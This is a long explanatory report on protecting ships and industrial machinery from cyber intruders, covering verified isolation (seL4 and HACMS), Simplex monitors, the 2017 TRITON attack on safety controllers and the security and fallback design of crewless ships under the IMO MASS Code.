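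The HACMS proofs also assume that the processors work correctly, so a flaw in a chip could break the isolation without contradicting any theorem. The proof that partitions cannot leak information does not cover timing channels, in which one program learns another's secrets from how long operations take. The Little Bird's flight computer ran a commercial operating system with no such proof. Cofer and colleagues accepted this because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

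Tests of compilers, the programs that translate source code for a processor, suggest that proof can prevent bugs in the parts of a program it covers. The computer scientist John Regehr tested several C compilers with random programs and reported 325 bugs. Some were in CompCert, whose developer had proved it correct, but Fisher and colleagues explain that these bugs lay in a part that the proof did not cover and in its model of the hardware. In six years of processor time, the tests found no errors in CompCert's proved middle part, where every other compiler had them.

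DARPA writes that the testers in the camera partition were "mathematically guaranteed" to remain there, but that guarantee holds only while all its assumptions do. The red team was more careful in its final report, where it called the vehicles "resilient against most forms of attack" and identified no failures of isolation in the verified components it assessed.

### Retrofitting an old system

Ships keep their controllers for decades, so few would benefit from a method that worked only on new software. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes how Boeing's engineers converted the Little Bird's mission computer in stages. They first ran the old software unchanged in a single partition on seL4, which added no security but made the next step possible. They then split it into several partitions with limited connections between them. Finally, they rewrote the parts that handled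 communications, encryption and mission control, and left the camera software as it was.

Boeing's engineers did most of this work, with some support from the researchers, which is encouraging for equipment makers. A shipowner could rarely do the same, because the work requires the source code and a processor that can run seL4, and an owner who bought a crane or engine controller from a supplier may have neither.

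### The Simplex design and a boat's stopping distance

Isolation keeps an intruder in the camera software from controlling the rudder. It doesn't help if the intruder has compromised the navigation software, which must be able to command the rudder. The navigation software may also be too complex to prove correct.

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, published an approach to this problem in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). His design, called Simplex, has a complex controller that normally runs the machine, a simple trusted controller that can keep it safe, and a monitor that switches between them. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), Sha explains that the monitor need only check whether the simple controller could still recover after the machine carried out a command, not whether the command is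 correct. If recovery might become impossible, the monitor rejects the command.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses rules Boeing developed for the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range the secondary controller can handle.

Consider an uncrewed boat heading for a pier at 5 metres a second. Its trusted controller can do one thing, which is to stop the boat. It takes one second to respond and then slows the boat by 0.5 metres a second every second:

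distance during the delay = 5 m/s × 1 s = 5 m

braking distance = 5² / (2 × 0.5) = 25 m

total = 30 m

The monitor must switch to the trusted controller before the boat is within 30 metres of the pier, or the boat will hit it. If the monitor checks the distance every half second, the boat can travel 2.5 metres between checks. If the boat's measured position may also be wrong by 5 metres, the monitor should switch at 37.5 metres or earlier.

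A current can add to the boat's stopping distance by carrying it along while it brakes, and so can an intruder who accelerates during the one-second delay.

| Situation | Distance during delay | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm water, as above | 5 m | 25 m | 30 m |
| Intruder accelerates at 0.5 m/s² during the delay | 5.25 m | 30.25 m | 35.5 m |
| Current of 1 m/s towards the pier | 6 m | 35 m | 41 m |
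| Damaged propeller halves the braking | 5 m | 50 m | 55 m |

With the damaged propeller, a monitor set to switch at 37.5 metres would act too late, even though its software worked perfectly. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, addresses this weakness and points out that a physical failure changes how a machine moves, so it may invalidate the original Simplex design. A boat also drifts with the current after its engine stops, so its fallback state may have to be holding position or anchoring.

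Sha developed Simplex to cope with software errors. An intruder is harder to contain because he may attack the monitor too. One of Sha's conditions is that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the trusted part. The University of Illinois paper *Attack-Resilient Simplex (ARSimplex) Architecture for Autopilot System* meets this condition by running normal and secure control software in separate environments on one processor. seL4 could provide the same separation. Sha also suggests building the trusted controller's logic directly into a chip's circuits, so that no operating system fault can affect it.

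An intruder can defeat the monitor by feeding it false sensor data, without changing its code. If the boat is 20 metres from the pier and its range sensor reports 60, the switch to the trusted controller will not happen in time. The trusted controller therefore needs a source of distance readings that the intruder cannot reach, for the same reason that a safety system should be independent of the controller it guards.

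### Limits on where a vehicle may go

Preventing collisions does not prevent theft. An intruder who controls the navigation software could steer the boat out of the harbour at a sensible speed and deliver it to an accomplice 20 kilometres away. As long as the boat kept well clear of piers and other ships, nothing would trigger the switch.

Stopping this intruder requires a separate check on the boat's location. In the last phase of HACMS, the researchers gave both aircraft geofencing software, which overrides other commands to keep the vehicle inside a defined area. On the Little Bird, they proved this software correct and used seL4 to protect it from tampering. Fisher and colleagues report that neither malware loaded by a disloyal maintenance worker nor malware hidden in a camera could make the helicopter leave its permitted zone.

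On a boat, the fence would need the same stopping allowance as the pier and a position source that cannot be spoofed. A fence around a harbour leaves a thief little room, but one drawn for an ocean voyage may enclose many places where he could board the vessel. A narrow corridor along the planned route would be stricter, but it would interfere when the boat has a good reason to leave it, such as avoiding another ship.

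### Stolen credentials and cost

The hardest objection to answer is that an intruder might steal an operator's credentials. The HACMS team assumed that an authorised user might give the aircraft any order, even an order to destroy itself, because a military operator might have reason to. Cofer and colleagues concede that if an attacker takes over such a user's identity, "no straightforward mitigation is possible".

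Designers can still reduce the damage. The Little Bird follows a NATO standard that gives ground stations different levels of authority, so a station with permission only to point the camera cannot steer the helicopter, and credentials stolen from it would be of limited use to a hijacker. A geofence also helps if the credentials for steering the vehicle don't let someone redraw the fence. A civilian boat has less need than a military aircraft to obey every order from one person, so its designers could require a second person's approval to redraw the fence.

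Another objection is cost. Fisher and colleagues report that seL4 took about two person-years to design and write and another eleven to prove correct, and that its developers spent nine more improving their tools. Other manufacturers can use seL4 without repeating this work because it is open source. But *The seL4 Microkernel* (2024), a paper on military ground vehicles, points out that the kernel lacks functions most products need, and that proving the additional software correct can be prohibitively expensive.

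HACMS largely avoided that expense by formally verifying only selected parts, writing other important software in a safer language and isolating the rest. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* claims that such systems can cost less than traditional testing. That is a developer's estimate, and it may not hold for a small deck-crane maker with no specialists in formal verification.

*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) presents an attack model that threatens vehicles that rely on only one of two defences, either the HACMS approach or runtime monitoring, in which software checks a vehicle's behaviour as it operates. This supports combining isolation with a monitor.

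### Use by 2025 and 2026

seL4 has reached ordinary products, most visibly in cars. NIO, a Chinese carmaker, began mass production of its ONVO L60 with an seL4-based operating system in September 2024. DARPA says that it has applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. In aviation, Collins Aerospace (2025) reported completing an initial integration of seL4 with mission software for uncrewed aircraft, a step well short of routine service.

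There is much less evidence for ships. During HACMS, researchers studied how the technology might protect the screens and controls a crew uses to supervise shipboard machinery, and they also studied small military ground robots. Fisher and colleagues report that some of these studies included a partial prototype. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors* lists a commercial voice system that controllers ashore can use to speak to ships' captains. It protects conversations about where a ship should go, but orders to the rudder still travel through other equipment.

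## 2017: an attack on a safety system

A safety system can protect a machine from a compromised controller only if the intruder cannot alter the safety system too. In 2017 intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and installed malware on them. Researchers named the malware TRITON or TRISIS, and US government analysts call it HatMan. The plant shut down automatically, which interrupted the attack and led investigators to discover it.

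US documents don't name the plant, and some call it a refinery. According to Hart Energy, a trade publication, the British government said it was in Saudi Arabia, and earlier accounts identified it as the Petro Rabigh complex on the Red Sea coast.

### What the safety controllers did

Ordinary controllers ran the plant's process, while Triconex controllers, made by Schneider Electric, monitored it for dangerous conditions. Dark Reading, a security news site, reports that the Triconex units covered burners and sulphur recovery, where a malfunction could have caused explosions or released toxic gas. If a burner's flame goes out, for example, unburnt fuel can collect in hot equipment and explode. A safety controller detects that the flame is out and shuts the fuel valve.

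*MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), an analysis by the US cyber security agency CISA, explains that a safety controller differs from an ordinary one mainly in its reliability. It often has several main processors and constantly checks itself for faults. Its designers decide in advance what will happen if it fails, so people at the plant can prepare for the worst case.

### The route in and the key switch

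The intruders first entered the plant's IT network, then moved through its OT network to the safety system, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). They should not have been able to reach the safety system from the OT network, but the plant had connected the two, against standard practice, as Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* notes.

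The controllers had one more barrier, a physical key switch. Engineers turn the key to "Program" to load new instructions and back to "Run" when they finish. At this plant, the key was set to Program during the attack. According to a US advisory reproduced by GCVE, a public database of software flaws, the malware needed both access to the safety network and a key in that position. Leaving the key in Program saves engineers a walk to the cabinet before the next change, but here it also let the intruders make changes remotely.

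Nothing else on the controller was likely to stop them. CISA found that the programming protocol required no authentication or encryption. Owners could restrict programming to approved network addresses, but an intruder on the engineers' workstation would have an approved address. Later Triconex models check a digital signature on new programs, but CISA warned that this was only a stopgap, because the signing credentials are stored on the engineers' workstation.

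Turning the key back to Run would not have shut the intruders out once they had installed TRITON, because the controller would then accept their commands whatever the key's position. *Ethernet Vulnerabilities in Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS)* (2020), by the industrial security company Dragos, describes separate flaws in the Triconex network module that an attacker could exploit with the key in Run, either to disrupt the safety system or to help prepare a later change to its logic.

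The FBI recommends that owners keep safety systems on isolated networks and never connect the engineers' programming workstations to any other network. If other systems need data from the safety controller, a one-way gateway can send it out without letting commands in. Operators' screens should show an alarm whenever the key is in the Program position. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also advised using this alarm, as well as removing the key and securing it.

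### Why the plant shut down

Programming errors in TRITON caused an anomaly that several safety controllers detected, and the plant entered a safe state. The intruders used the malware in June and August 2017. The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes two automatic emergency shutdowns. CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* (2022), written with the FBI and the Department of Energy, says that the refinery was down for several days.

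The June shutdown evidently did not drive the intruders out. The FBI says that after the August attack they got back into a file server to learn how the plant had responded.

The controllers' self-checks helped keep the plant safe, but the plant was also lucky. CISA's analysts corrected the known errors in a copy of the malware and confirmed that it could then run an attacker's instructions on a controller. A more careful attacker might have stayed hidden until the plant needed its safety system.

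Disabling a safety system does no immediate harm while the process is running normally, but it becomes dangerous if something else goes wrong or the intruder makes it go wrong. CISA thought it very likely that someone had developed a second component to attack the ordinary control system at the same time, though none was known as of 2019. The Department of Justice alleges that the conspirators designed TRITON to let the plant run unsafely while appearing normal. This resembles how Stuxnet deceived the centrifuge operators.

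TRITON's makers also had to know their target well. They wrote it for one controller model and a small range of its software versions, and Trend Micro thinks they must have had a similar unit to study.

RFE/RL's *U.S. Puts Sanctions On Russian Research Institution Tied to Malware* reported that the US Treasury sanctioned TsNIIKhM, a Russian government research institute, on 23 October 2020. In June 2021 a US grand jury indicted Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute, and prosecutors unsealed the charges on 24 March 2022. He faces two counts concerning damage to an energy facility, each with a maximum of 20 years in prison, and one count of conspiracy to commit computer fraud. The indictment also accuses the group of trying unsuccessfully to break into the computers of a US refinery owner in 2018. No court has tested these allegations.

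### The arithmetic of independence

A simple calculation shows why intruders who can reach the safety system are so dangerous. Suppose that an intruder has a 1 percent chance each year of compromising a machine's controller and will then command something dangerous. Suppose also that the safety system has a 1 percent chance of failing when the machine needs it. If the two are independent, harm requires both:

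0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 a year

Now suppose that the same intruder can disable the safety system half the time:

0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 1 in 200 a year

The risk is fifty times greater, although the controller is no easier to compromise and the safety equipment is just as reliable. The figures are only illustrative, because nobody has good estimates of these chances for ships, but they help a designer decide what to improve. The table shows the yearly risk with the original safety system and with one that is ten times more reliable.

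| Chance that the intruder can disable protection | Protection fails by itself 1% of the time | Protection fails by itself 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,100 |
| 10% | 1 in 920 | 1 in 990 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

Better equipment helps a great deal if the intruder cannot reach it. If the intruder has a 10 percent chance of disabling it, the improvement almost disappears, and the owner would do better to spend the money on separating the two systems.

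### Attacks on safety logic in 2026

The last row of the table describes a machine whose controller also runs its protection. An intruder who can reprogram that controller can change the machine's control and protection at once, and attackers in 2026 showed interest in doing so.

Slowik (2026), in *Implications of Recent CISA Disclosures on Iranian OT System Targeting*, discusses a July CISA update on CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The group had uploaded malicious project files, which contain a controller's program, to override safety-critical logic. Copia's *Reading the Two Summer 2026 PLC Joint Advisories Together* adds that the attackers left the downstream logic running and manipulated operators' displays. The Saudi plant stopped, but a plant attacked this way can keep running without its protection.

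Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) analyses CyberAv3ngers' campaign against controllers exposed to the internet. IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) summarises the findings. The group targeted water and energy organisations in the United States and Britain. Changes to control and safety logic degraded alarms and left operators unable to see or control the process. The group needed no custom malware. The researchers think it probably connected to the controllers with the standard software that engineers use to program them.

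TRITON's developers had to write special software for one make of safety controller. An attacker may need only an ordinary engineering program if the safety logic is in a controller that anyone can reach from the internet. None of these attacks involved a ship, but they give shipowners a reason to check whether each machine's protection runs in the same controller that operates it.

### Hardwired and networked protection on ships

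Some of a ship's safety systems are out of an intruder's reach. A spring or weight holds a basic pressure-relief valve on a cargo tank shut until the vapour pressure pushes it open, so no network message can keep it closed. Tankers also have valves that a computer can operate, so the allegation that intruders gained access to gas carriers' safety valves in 2026 means little unless we know which valves they were.

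Engine overspeed trips vary more. If a propeller lifts out of the water in heavy seas, the engine has little to push against and speeds up. The governor normally responds by reducing the fuel. If the governor fails, the trip cuts off the fuel, typically at 15 to 20 percent above the rated speed. With a 15 percent margin, a generator engine rated at 720 revolutions a minute would trip at 828. An intruder who controls the governor could not push the engine far beyond the trip speed if the trip has its own speed sensor and its own means of stopping the fuel.

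Some trips are purely mechanical, with a spring-loaded weight that flies outward when the engine turns too fast. Others are electronic. These can also be safe from network attacks, but designers need to check whether someone can change their speed limit through a service connection.

Two emergency stop buttons that look identical may work differently. On one winch, the button directly breaks the circuit that powers the motor and holds the brake off. On another, it signals the controller to stop the motor. Both pass a routine test, but the second may do nothing if an intruder has changed the controller's program.

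Crane load limits are harder to hardwire because the safe load depends on how far the boom reaches. As a simplified example, take a crane with a limit of 300 tonne-metres:

at a reach of 10 m, maximum load = 300 / 10 = 30 tonnes

at a reach of 20 m, maximum load = 300 / 20 = 15 tonnes

If an intruder makes a 20-metre reach look like 10 metres, the limiter will allow twice the safe load. The limiter therefore needs its own reach sensor and its own computer, separate from the one that moves the crane. On a hydraulic crane, a relief valve can also limit the hoist's pull by capping its pressure, even if both computers are wrong. An intruder cannot reprogram the valve, although it does not adjust the limit for reach.

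Hardwired protection has disadvantages too. A relief valve can stick and a relay can fail without anyone noticing, so the crew must test them. A networked safety controller can detect many of its own faults, record what happened before a shutdown and apply more complicated rules. For a dangerous machine, the best arrangement is often a separate safety controller that sends data out through a one-way gateway, with a simple hardwired device as a backup for the worst failures.

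### Overrides and bypasses

Crews sometimes have good reason to prevent a safety system from acting. A master whose engine is overheating near rocks may choose to ruin the engine rather than lose the ship. SOLAS, the main international treaty on ship safety, requires automated propulsion systems to warn the officer on watch before a slowdown or shutdown and to allow time to intervene. It makes an exception where intervention would quickly destroy the engine, such as during overspeed.

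An override is safest as a physical switch on the bridge or beside the engine, wired directly to the protection system. If it is a button on a networked screen, an intruder may be able to operate it too.

A 2026 attack on an Israeli food producer shows how an intruder can misuse a manual mode meant for operators. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that the intruder switched valves in a refrigeration system to manual and held them open. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. The intruder also locked out the operators by changing the central controller's credentials, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. An independent trip that shut down the compressors when it detected liquid at their inlet might have saved them.

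The same article argues that such attacks remain rare because few intruders know enough about the machinery, which is a fair point about ships too. Sending a command to a valve is easy, but the intruder had to know which valves would ruin the compressors.

Technicians also disable protection during tests and repairs. This is called a bypass, and someone may forget to remove it when the work ends. Suppose a bypass is left on for one month of the year. If the intruder strikes at random, the earlier figures imply that the yearly risk rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,100. But an intruder who can see the bypass on the network can wait for it, in which case the safety system gives no protection and the risk rises to 1 in 100.

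The key at the Saudi plant was a similar hazard, a maintenance setting left on during normal operation, and the remedy is similar. A bypass should require a physical key, show a continuous alarm on the bridge and in the engine control room, and expire after a few hours unless someone renews it. An engineer should also check every bypass before the ship sails.

### When the shutdown is the danger

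Stopping made the Saudi plant safer, but it may not make a ship safer in a narrow channel, where the ship needs propulsion to stay clear of the banks and other ships. This is a serious objection to adding more automatic protection, and the *Viking Sky* blackout illustrates it. Norwegian investigators found that the generator engines had too little lubricating oil for the ship's motion in heavy seas. When the oil pressure fell, the engines' protection shut them down, which may have saved the engines but nearly caused the loss of the ship.

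An intruder could deliberately cause a shutdown by sending false oil-pressure readings or exploiting a flaw in the safety controller itself, much as researchers abused the emergency stop on the Raven II surgical robot. In 2025 Rockwell Automation disclosed a flaw in some of its GuardLogix safety controllers that let a remote user without special privileges cause a fault the controller could not recover from by itself. *Public ICS Disclosures* (Coyle, 2025) lists a flaw in another GuardLogix model that October. Rockwell issued corrected software for both. If a ship's fallback state is a stopped engine, crashing the safety controller could endanger the ship, even though such flaws may not let an intruder command a machine.

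Designers answer the objection by matching the response to how quickly a fault would cause harm. Overspeed can wreck an engine in seconds, so the trip must shut it down at once. A slow rise in cooling-water temperature leaves time for an alarm and then a reduction in power. For an ordinary ship, the power needed rises roughly with the cube of speed, so an engine at half power still gives about 79 percent of full speed. The ship can keep steering while the officer looks for a safe place to stop.

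A safety trip can also depend on a vote among several sensors. If each of three oil-pressure sensors has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm during a voyage, a trip that requires two to agree has about a 3 in 10,000 chance of being set off falsely, provided that the faults are independent. Voting does little against an intruder who can falsify all three readings over one network. Separate wiring for the sensors prevents that, and a second engine with its own protection gives the ship a backup.

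The wiring also has to suit the machine. On a winch, designers can design the emergency-stop circuit so that a broken wire stops the motor and applies the brake. For a ship's only propulsion engine, they may prefer a circuit that needs power to stop the engine and raises an alarm if a wire breaks, so that a loose connection doesn't leave the ship adrift.

The override is the last defence against a false shutdown, and it depends on someone who can judge whether the engine or the ship is in greater danger. On a crewless ship that person may be ashore, and would have to send the decision to the engine over a communications link that an intruder could block or imitate.

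## 2017 to 2026: crewless ships commanded from shore

A crewless ship has a rudder, an engine and controllers like any other ship, but no one aboard to switch off the autopilot or walk aft to the steering gear. If an intruder takes control of the rudder, the operator ashore has to regain it over a network that the intruder may also be on.

In 2017 the Norwegian companies Yara and Kongsberg began developing the *Yara Birkeland*, a battery-powered container ship with an automatic mooring system. The Chinese container ship *Zhi Fei*, which started regular voyages near Qingdao in 2022, can switch between control by a crew on the bridge, by remote operators and by its own software. MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* reported in 2026 that there were still few such ships, but that successful trials were becoming more common.

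iTrust, SUTD (2023) published guidelines on the cyber security of autonomous ships, a companion to its guide for crewed ones. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, adopted a code for designing and operating these vessels. The text of this MASS Code appears in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). MASS stands for maritime autonomous surface ship, a term that also covers ships with some crew aboard.

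### Four systems in place of a crew

The iTrust guidelines concentrate on crewless ships controlled from shore. They divide the equipment into four systems. People monitor or command the ship from the shore control centre. The communication system connects the centre to the ship, by satellite far out at sea and by mobile networks or radio near the coast. On board, the autonomous navigation system works out where the ship is, what is around it and where it should go. The autonomous ship controller turns the navigation system's plans into commands and runs the engine, anchors, mooring lines, stability and cargo equipment.

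Suppose a fishing boat crosses ahead. The navigation system detects it with radar and cameras, predicts its path and picks a turn to starboard. The ship controller turns the rudder. Meanwhile, the communication system sends the picture ashore, where an operator can accept or override the turn. An intruder could hide the boat, alter the turn, delay the picture or impersonate the operator.

iTrust warns that a ship of this kind cannot reliably judge when a situation is beyond its abilities, so the operators have to watch for trouble themselves. An operator with several ships to watch may notice late, and then needs time to understand the situation before taking over.

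### How iTrust rated the risks

iTrust's method grew out of failure modes, effects and criticality analysis, which engineers use to list the ways each part of a machine can fail and to rank them by seriousness. Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology extended this technique to deliberate attacks in a study of autonomous passenger ferries for city waterways. They took their list of possible attacks from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' techniques. iTrust worked with a scholar from the same university and used a later version that also draws on MITRE ATLAS, a similar catalogue for attacks on artificial intelligence.

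The analysts start with the whole ship and divide it until they reach individual devices. The anchoring and mooring system, for example, consists of a server running AI software, some programmable controllers and a network switch. For each device they identify the possible attacks and score each one by its likelihood, impact and how easily someone would detect it. They then add up the scores to rate the larger systems.

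This produced more than 5,000 scores. The table gives the number of risks at each level for a few of the components.

| Component | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation and situational awareness | 427 | 32 | 2 |
| Ballast water management | 33 | 10 | 1 |
| Cranes | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Radar | 604 | 0 | 0 |
| Dynamic positioning controller | 601 | 0 | 0 |
| Anchoring and mooring AI server | 456 | 0 | 0 |
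| Thrusters | 16 | 0 | 0 |

iTrust rated only three risks across the whole ship as high and 48 as medium. It put every component with at least one medium or high risk in its high-risk category, and added radar and the dynamic positioning controller because each had more than 600 low risks. Among the larger systems, it rated situational awareness, engine control, stability and cargo handling as high risk; the satellite link, route planning and collision avoidance as medium; and anchoring and mooring as low.

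The scores help a designer find weak points, but they are a poor guide to which failure would do the most harm. A server running ordinary software matches hundreds of catalogue entries and the thrusters match only 16, yet losing the thrusters could be worse. iTrust reasonably assumed a high risk at the shore control centre but did not score it, so the 5,000 scores do not cover the one place that can command several ships. The low rating for anchoring is also doubtful for a ship that relies on its anchor when the link fails.

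### The recommended protections

iTrust recommends that the shore control centre require a second proof of identity besides a password, limit each account to its user's duties, segment its networks, and test staff with mock phishing emails. The ship should also authenticate certain commands before carrying them out. The communication system should have encryption, several frequency bands and a backup link, and the ship controller should have spare equipment that restarts quickly. The navigation system should compare readings from different sensors and switch to another method when the satellite position looks wrong.

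These measures are sound, except for iTrust's advice to encrypt AIS broadcasts, which are useful only because any nearby ship can read them. A digital signature would let receivers check the sender and leave the message readable. The IMO session that adopted the MASS Code also set standards for a newer radio system, VDES, which should be able to authenticate AIS messages. Even so, a ship with a spoofed GPS receiver would sign and broadcast a false position.

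### A stolen operator account

Suppose an operator at a shore control centre that runs four coastal ships types her password into a false login page. If the account opens only the centre's email, the intruder has reached the lowest level of compromise, entry to IT. But if it opens a control station, he can command the ships immediately, without needing a flaw in their software, because their designers made them obey that station. Message tags don't stop him, since the station adds valid tags to his orders.

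An intruder who turns a ship has caused a physical effect, but he achieves takeover only if no one can overrule him. Under the MASS Code, only one place should be able to control a ship at a time. This prevents contradictory orders, but an intruder who has control could use it to shut everyone else out. The master's station therefore needs priority over the others, and the staff need a separate way to cut off a control station they no longer trust. If both safeguards work, the intruder causes a physical effect without achieving takeover, but if neither works, he may take over all four ships.

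The staff need to regain control quickly. If they recover ships one at a time and each takes five minutes, the fourth ship stays under the intruder's control for 20 minutes. At 10 knots it covers more than six kilometres in that time. A single switch that disconnects the whole fleet is faster, but it sends every ship into its fallback state at once, which might satisfy an intruder who only wants to stop traffic.

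Designers can limit the damage by giving each account authority over only one ship. The Code also calls for the master to check and approve any change to the voyage plan before the ship uses it. An intruder with an ordinary operator's account could then turn a ship for a while but could not send it to a new destination, provided the ship itself enforces the approval. The intruder may be able to bypass a check that runs only on the shore station.

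### Imaginary ships on a collision course

iTrust describes an attack in which someone feeds imaginary vessels to the collision avoidance system and so forces the ship onto a chosen track. The attacker might do this through a compromised sensor aboard, or by radio, because AIS receivers accept messages from anyone.

Suppose false AIS messages show a ship approaching from starboard. The international collision rules generally oblige a motor vessel to give way to another on its starboard side, so the software turns 20 degrees to starboard. At 10 knots, or 5.14 metres a second:

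sideways speed = 5.14 × sin 20° ≈ 1.76 m/s

time to move 500 m off the route = 500 / 1.76 ≈ 284 s

In less than five minutes, the false ship has made the real one steer half a kilometre off its route. The Code calls for limits on how far a ship may stray from its plan, and for an alert to the master when the ship needs to deviate. If the limit is 500 metres and the software stops the ship there, the attacker can't send it any further off course, but may have only wanted it to stop.

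This attack has a physical effect but falls short of takeover, because the attacker can influence the rudder but not command it, and the operator ashore can still override the turn. The attacker would come closer to takeover by also controlling the pictures the operator sees. iTrust mentions replacing a live camera feed with a recording, which would deceive the operator as Stuxnet deceived the centrifuge staff. A crewless ship has no officer aboard who could check the feed by looking out of the window.

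The usual remedy for false AIS contacts is to compare sensors, because radar and cameras should also pick up a real ship at close range. But software that ignored every unconfirmed contact might ignore a real vessel hidden by a headland or heavy rain. A designer could let an unconfirmed contact slow the ship but not turn it out of its corridor, which would limit an attacker with a radio to delaying the ship.

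### Detecting a lost or suspect link

Every crewless ship needs a fallback state, the condition it enters when its link or controller fails. Under the MASS Code, a ship enters this state when it leaves its "operational envelope", the range of conditions in which it can operate safely. A ship with two satellite terminals can carry on within its envelope if one fails, but may have to enter a fallback state if both do.

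A simple way to detect a lost link is for the shore control centre to send a short message every second, with an authentication tag and a number that goes up each time. If the ship receives no valid message for, say, 30 seconds, it treats the link as lost. Lengthening delays can be an earlier sign of trouble.

A suspect link is harder to handle. A message with a wrong authentication tag or a repeated sequence number suggests interference, but if a ship stopped whenever it received one, anyone with a suitable transmitter could stop it. The ship should instead discard the message, alert the operators and judge the link only by the time since the last valid message.

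Orders from a stolen account look valid to the ship, so people ashore usually have to notice the intrusion. The Code calls for early detection of a breach at the control centre and a separate mechanism for shutting off the centre's communications and control. The ship then enters a fallback state, or someone takes control from elsewhere, possibly aboard the ship. The compromised centre should reconnect only after someone has confirmed that it is secure.

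### Choosing a fallback state

No single fallback state is safe everywhere.

| Fallback state | Where it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue on the approved route | A busy lane, while onboard navigation works | The ship depends entirely on its own sensors |
| Slow down | Open water with little traffic | Faster ships close in from behind, and the rudder has less effect |
| Hold position | Deep water with room to wait | The ship uses up fuel or battery and needs a reliable position |
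| Anchor | Shallow water away from traffic | The anchor may drag, and the ship stays in one known place |

The Code calls for fallback responses that the owner can test. Depending on the risk assessment, a ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time. Its anchors should work by remote or automatic command in an emergency.

Making the fallback independent of the satellite link is difficult, because a jammer that blocks the link may also block GPS. A ship that holds position by GPS would then lose both the link and its fallback. The Simplex design has the same weakness. The ship could instead use radar to measure its distance from the coast, or anchor if the water is shallow enough.

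### A lost link in a traffic lane

In this example, a crewless coastal ship is travelling at 10 knots in a one-way traffic lane, six nautical miles from the end of the lane. Another ship is two nautical miles behind it, doing 15 knots. The link fails, and the crewless ship covers about 150 metres in the 30 seconds it waits before treating the link as lost. The table shows how soon the other ship would catch up, ignoring the time needed to change speed.

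| Response | Closing speed | Time until the other ship catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Continue at 10 knots | 5 knots | 24 minutes |
| Slow to 5 knots | 10 knots | 12 minutes |
| Stop | 15 knots | 8 minutes |

The collision rules require an overtaking ship to keep clear, so stopping need not cause an accident, but it cuts the overtaking crew's time to react by two thirds. A stopped ship also drifts, and a one-knot current across the lane would carry it onto a shoal one nautical mile away in an hour. Anchoring in the lane is worse, and the collision rules require ships to avoid it as far as practicable.

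If its sensors and engine are working, the ship should continue along the lane and give way to other vessels as usual. It reaches the end after 36 minutes, turns off to a waiting area that the master approved before departure, and anchors there or holds position. Meanwhile, it keeps trying its other links. If one comes back, the operator should check the ship's surroundings before taking control, because taking over mid-turn could cause the collision the software was avoiding.

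If the engine fails as well, the ship can no longer keep out of the way. It should then show the lights or shapes for a vessel not under command and, if it is drifting towards rocks, anchor, even if it is in the lane.

### Provoking a fallback state by jamming

A predictable fallback state lets an outsider influence a ship without breaking into any computer. Suppose a gang learns that the coastal ship always goes to the same waiting area when it loses its link. One boat follows the ship and jams its signals, while another waits in that area. The ship, working as designed, then sails to the second boat.

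The jamming has a physical effect, but it doesn't give the gang control of the ship, because the gang can trigger only a response that the designers chose. Once aboard, the gang may be able to disable the ship's systems by hand or tow the ship away.

A jammer on shore covers a limited area, so a ship that keeps moving after losing its link may sail out of range and reconnect. A ship that stops where the signal failed may stay jammed for as long as the attacker likes. A second link on different frequencies also makes jamming harder.

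The master can choose the waiting area from several safe ones before each voyage and keep the choice secret. Nearby ships need to predict how the vessel will manoeuvre, and inspectors need to test its response, but neither requires the waiting area to be public.

### Evidence from real vessels and ports

Capturing an uncrewed boat may take no computer skills. In 2022 Iranian naval vessels seized three Saildrone Explorers, small uncrewed sailing craft that the US Navy was using for surveillance. They took one in tow in the Gulf and hauled the other two aboard in the Red Sea, but released all three after American forces confronted them. On a small boat, detecting someone coming alongside may be as valuable as better encryption.

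A network attack is harder to recognise from a distance. A boat that stops responding may have broken down, lost its connection or followed an intruder's commands. The MASS Code calls for ships to keep at least 30 days of records, including remote commands and automated decisions. These could help investigators work out which happened, if an intruder cannot erase them.

Some of the evidence that iTrust cites has limited relevance to crewless ships. Drug traffickers redirected containers at the port of Antwerp by breaking into a terminal's computer system ashore, without needing to command a ship. iTrust also quotes the security company Naval Dome's claim that attacks on operational technology rose by 900 percent in three years. The yearly counts in the guidelines rise by 520 percent, from 50 in 2017 to 310 in 2019, and they are not specific to crewless ships.

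### The MASS Code as of December 2026

The MASS Code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026). Under the IMO timetable published by MarineLink, a working group will start in December 2026 to plan how countries will gather experience with the Code. The IMO intends to develop a mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

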